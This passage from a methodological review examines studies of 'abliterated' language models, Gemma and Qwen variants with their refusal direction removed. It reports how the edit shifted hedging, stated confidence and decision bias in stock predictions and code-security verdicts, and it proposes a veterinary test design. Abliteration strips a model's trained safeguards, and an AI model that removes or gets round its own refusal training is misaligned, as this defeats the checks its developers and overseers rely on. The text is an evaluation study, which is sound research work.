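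The use of uncertainty words, which bears directly on hedging, fell by a quarter in Gemma and almost two-thirds in Qwen. Longer text can't explain the fall in Qwen, because its self-critiques grew by only a few words and would have had to grow to 2.7 times their length. Concessive phrases such as "although" became more common at the same time. The edited models seem to have kept raising objections to their own judgements while expressing uncertainty less often. However, the word list was written after the runs, so the finding needs to be repeated on new data before anyone relies on it.

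The change in average confidence has a similar weakness, because Fafuła had registered the share of low-confidence decisions instead. That share was close to zero in every model, as might be expected. If a model choosing between two options rates its call as probably wrong, it should make the other call, so its confidence should rarely drop below 0.5. The values in a separate field for the model's chance of being wrong were also of no use for comparing the models.

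Qwen's choices were about as stable across the five repetitions after the edit as before. The edit made the model express less doubt and report higher confidence, but it had little effect on this sign of doubt in its behaviour. Fafuła concludes that the edit changed what the model reports but not how decisively it acts.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later commit to its answer or abstain substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction for stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. These results give some reason to expect that an edit that raises stated confidence would also make a model commit more often.

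The two results may be compatible, because Fafuła's models could not abstain. The edited Qwen might well have passed on fewer shares than the original if the task had allowed it. Agreement between repeated predictions is also hard to interpret when an edit changes how often the model predicts a rise. If a model predicts a rise for a share in 50% of runs, two runs agree 50% of the time. If an edit makes it predict a rise in 62% of runs, two runs agree 53% of the time. The same shift lowers agreement for a share that the model expected to fall, so the two effects can cancel in the average.

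Profit would have been an even worse measure. When Warsaw's main index rose, the edited Gemma's calls returned 0.57% a week, compared with −0.04% for the original. When the index fell, they returned −0.61%, compared with +0.05%. A lean towards predicting "up" produces this pattern without any skill. It also raises accuracy when most shares rise. If 60% of shares rise and a model that guesses at random starts predicting a rise 62% of the time instead of half the time, its accuracy increases from 50% to 52.4%. A tester who happened to pick a good quarter for the market would mistake this increase for better judgement.

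### How two faulty comparisons came about

In Fafuła's pilot study, the abliterated model expressed less doubt than the original and no longer gave low-confidence answers. But the two models had been compressed with different quantizers. When Fafuła repeated the comparison with uncompressed 16-bit weights, the use of uncertainty words fell in both model families, but no other change went in the same direction in both. The compression may have produced the pilot's other results.

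The second fault was in the main study. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt without causing an error message. Fafuła caught this by counting tokens, then collected all of that model's results again with the original model's template.

Fafuła suspects that such faults are typical of research on models that hobbyists have modified, though two cases in one project can't establish that. The cases do show that either fault can go unnoticed in an ordinary run, since the outputs looked normal both times, and that a tester who expects to find a loss of doubt can mistake a mismatch in compression for one.

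### Freer speech, damage or a change of lean

Fafuła argues against the explanation that removing refusals only reveals a tendency that safety training had suppressed, such as optimism about shares in Gemma. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove. And if the edit had removed an inhibition, confidence should have risen in both model families, but it rose only in Qwen.

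The first reply is weaker than it looks because safety training may also teach a model to tone down financial advice without refusing to give it, and a count of refusals wouldn't reveal this. The second reply depends on a fall of 0.008 in Gemma, less than one point on a scale of 100. Fafuła reports that the confidence intervals for the two families don't overlap, which shows that the families reacted differently but not that they moved in opposite directions. A large rise in Qwen and almost no change in Gemma would fit an inhibition that was stronger in Qwen. It would also fit if the refusal direction overlapped with doubt more in one model than in the other, which Fafuła suggests measuring but did not measure.

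Fafuła argues against the idea that abliteration just made the models worse, pointing out that every reply had the required format and that the edited Qwen, whose confidence and vocabulary changed the most, matched the original on measures of capability. Damage should also have made the calls noisier instead of pushing them steadily one way. This is good evidence against a general breakdown, but any edit of the same size might have had the same effect, because deleting a direction shifts activations systematically and so could push the calls one way. Only a control edit that deletes a random direction would settle this, and the study didn't include one.

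Fafuła also concedes that the optimism may be a general tendency to agree, unrelated to finance. One way to test this is to ask the edited model whether a share will rise and, separately, whether the same share will fall. If it answers yes to each question more often than the original model does, it has become more likely to answer yes in general.

A further ambiguity is whether the edited models expected more shares to rise or needed less evidence to say so. Smolin and Wilder's model of choice can separate the two. It relates the chance *P* that a model chooses an option to its hidden belief *z*, between 0 and 1, that the option is the right one:

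ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*z*/(1 − *z*))

Here *b* is how strongly the choice depends on the model's belief, and *a* is the model's tendency to pick that option regardless of belief. With *b* = 2 and *a* = 0, a model that assigns a 45% chance to a rise predicts one in 40% of runs. If an edit raises *a* to 1, the model predicts a rise in 65% of runs with the same belief, because the belief above which it predicts a rise in most runs has dropped from 50% to 38%. To estimate *a* and *b*, the tester needs several kinds of answer about each case, such as a probability, a plain choice and a choice with stated costs. Fafuła's models gave only one call per reply and their confidence in it, which isn't enough to estimate both.

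The study is also limited because both edited models came from one maker and all the decisions came from one task, in Polish, with the model in one assigned role. The 18 weeks were mostly good for the market. Fafuła knew how each share had moved but didn't publish a calibration score against those outcomes. The released data contain every decision, so someone else could calculate one.

### Judging code for security flaws

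*Beyond Refusal* (July 2026) compares original and abliterated models on a task that does depend on skill. Its researchers gave samples of program code to Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B and an abliterated version of each, and asked whether the code contained a security flaw. In further tasks, the models had to name the type of flaw, point to the faulty lines, or repair them. Each task came in three wordings, ranging from a neutral request for a code review to one full of security terms.

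| Task | Gemma, original → edited | Qwen, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw or no flaw, correct verdicts | 58.4% → 57.2% | 55.7% → 56.8% |
| Correct type of flaw | 19.3% → 18.5% | 13.5% → 15.8% |
| First choice of line is faulty | 9.0% → 10.1% | 4.1% → 7.0% |

On the yes-or-no verdict, the edited Gemma did slightly worse and the edited Qwen slightly better. Each model gave 3,600 verdicts, so treating the two runs as separate samples gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for the difference, which is as large as the differences observed. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. In both families, the edited model was better at finding the faulty lines, though all the scores were low. These results don't suggest that removing refusals made the models' judgement much worse.

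The study can't show whether the edited models became more or less cautious, because it counts each verdict only as right or wrong, without separating false alarms from missed flaws or measuring confidence. A large change in caution could therefore leave the score steady, as in this invented example with 500 flawed and 500 sound pieces of code.

| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found (of 500) | 300 | 420 |
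| Flaws missed | 200 | 80 |
| False alarms (of 500) | 220 | 340 |
| Correct verdicts | 58% | 58% |

In this example, the edited model calls 76% of the code flawed, against 52% for the original. Its *d*′, which measures how well a model separates two kinds of case, is 0.5 against 0.4, so it distinguishes sound code from flawed code about as well as before, but it reports a flaw on less evidence. This would be the counterpart of the lean that Fafuła found. A programmer would notice it at once, because false alarms have risen by half. The published scores can't show whether anything like this happened.

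The scoring also gives no credit for admitting doubt. A reply scores zero if it fails a check for usable answers, and a reply saying that the code sample is too short to judge would presumably fail. The edited Qwen gave more unusable answers to the yes-or-no question, 8.3% against 3.4%. Some of these could be admissions of doubt, but they could equally be answers in the wrong format.

One of the study's measures does bear on enacted uncertainty. The researchers kept the code the same, varied the wording of the request, and counted how often Gemma named a different type of flaw than it had under neutral wording. The original model changed its answer in 28 to 33% of cases, with more changes as the request included more security terms. The edited model changed its answer in about 29%, so it was slightly more consistent. That doesn't imply better judgement, because both models kept the same label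 about 70% of the time but got fewer than one label in five right, so most of the labels they repeated were wrong.

In the repair task, a model that is more willing to act can appear to have better judgement. On 177 requests to repair Java programs, the edited Gemma produced a usable patch 68% of the time and the original 30%. Most of the gap arose because the original produced fewer usable patches when requests used security terms. It produced them for 32 of 59 neutral requests but only 8 of 59 with the heaviest security wording. On the neutral requests, the original had two fully successful repairs and the edited model one. The original was also ahead on neutral requests in two other sets of programs, by 6 to 5 in Python and 7 to 4 in C and C++. These counts are too small to rank the models, but they give no sign that the edited model repairs code better when the wording is neutral.

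The pairs may also be imperfectly matched. Both Gemma files use the same four-bit format, but a third party made the edited one, and the study used it as released. The Qwen files also came from two different makers. Fafuła's pilot gives reason for some caution about differences of one or two points between compressed models. The researchers ran everything at temperature zero, so they have no repeated answers to show how stable each verdict was.

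### Building a decision task in another field

A veterinary version of the test might have the models judge whether a dog that drinks too much has diabetes. The tester would collect first-visit notes from a clinic that then gives every such dog a blood test, because a clinic that tests only the worrying cases has no outcome for the rest. Both models would get the same notes, with no search tool and no later entries that reveal the result. The cases should be unpublished or more recent than the models' training data.

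The notes should vary in the strength of their evidence. The tester can delete one telling finding, such as weight loss, from each case and present both versions. A careful model should be less sure when the finding is missing. If the original model's confidence drops by 15 points on average and the edited model's by 3, the edit has made the model less responsive to evidence, even if both models have the same average confidence.

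Real cases show whether a dog had diabetes, but not how likely diabetes was given the notes. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tasks for which the correct probability is known. A tester could likewise write cases from a table of how often each sign occurs in diabetic and healthy dogs, give the model the table, and calculate the correct probability with Bayes' rule. Such cases are artificial, but they let the tester measure overconfidence in each case, and the results don't depend on what the model knows about dogs.

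The same work also tells the model the penalty for each mistake, because otherwise a bold choice could reflect a different view of the stakes. In the dog example, the model might lose 5 points for a wrong call and 1 point for referring the dog to a specialist. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, making the call loses 5 × (1 − *p*) points on average, which is less than 1 only when *p* is above 0.8. A model that puts its chance at 0.7 should therefore refer the dog. If the edited model still gives 0.7 but now makes the call, its choices have become bolder while its stated confidence has stayed the same.

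The answer needs separate fields for the choice, the confidence and the reasons against the choice. In a diabetes task, it is better to ask for the probability of diabetes, from 0 to 1, than for the model's confidence in its own choice, which would rarely fall below 0.5. Models that handle numbers badly can pick from a list of phrases instead. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used ten phrases, from "no chance" to "almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale.

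The reasons a model gives against its own judgement are more informative than a count of its hedging words. For example, "The dog is taking prednisone, which also causes thirst" is a real objection but contains no hedge. A grader who can't see which model wrote the answer can count the objections that the notes support. The tester can then check whether wrong judgements come with more of these objections than correct ones.

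The fields can affect one another. *Nudgeability* (2026) found that confident or doubtful language in a prompt changed how often a model answered a question rather than delegating it, by more than 60 percentage points in the largest cases. These changes were only weakly related to whether the model could have answered alone. A model's own text may have the same effect, so writing a paragraph of objections first could lower the confidence it then reports. Yamin's method prevents this by asking for the probability and the choice in separate conversations. If everything has to fit in one reply, the choice should come first, and the order of the fields should be the same for both models. The frozen notes also need checking for phrases such as "almost certainly diabetic", which could influence the model more than the evidence does.

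To measure enacted uncertainty, the tester can record referrals and repeat each case several times, or have the model bet on its answers. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet play money on their predictions. Qwen 3 Max mostly bet heavily on easy items and very little where it was unsure, but in one round it bet the minimum on every question. A single round of betting may therefore reflect a temporary strategy more than doubt about particular cases.

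Half the prompts should ask whether the dog has diabetes and half whether it is free of diabetes, to separate a lean towards one diagnosis from a readiness to agree. A model's two probabilities for the same dog should add up to 1, but even the unedited model's may not. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) put 14 related questions about a share on a given day to GPT-OSS-120B. In 48 of 100 such cases, the answers contradicted one another enough for a trader to make at least 0.1% of the stake whatever the price did. Such contradictions would therefore count against the edit only if they increased after it.

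With these fields, the tester can compare the pattern of changes, not just a single score. Each row of the table assumes that the edited model's judgements are no more accurate than the original's.

| Change after the edit | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Fewer hedges, same probabilities, same referrals | The wording has changed, and readers may trust the model too much |
| Higher stated confidence, same referrals | The reported number has come loose from the decision |
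| Same probabilities, fewer referrals | The model needs less certainty before it acts |
| Higher stated confidence, fewer referrals | Overconfidence has reached the decisions |
| More diagnoses of diabetes, same referrals | The model's lean has changed, not its doubt |
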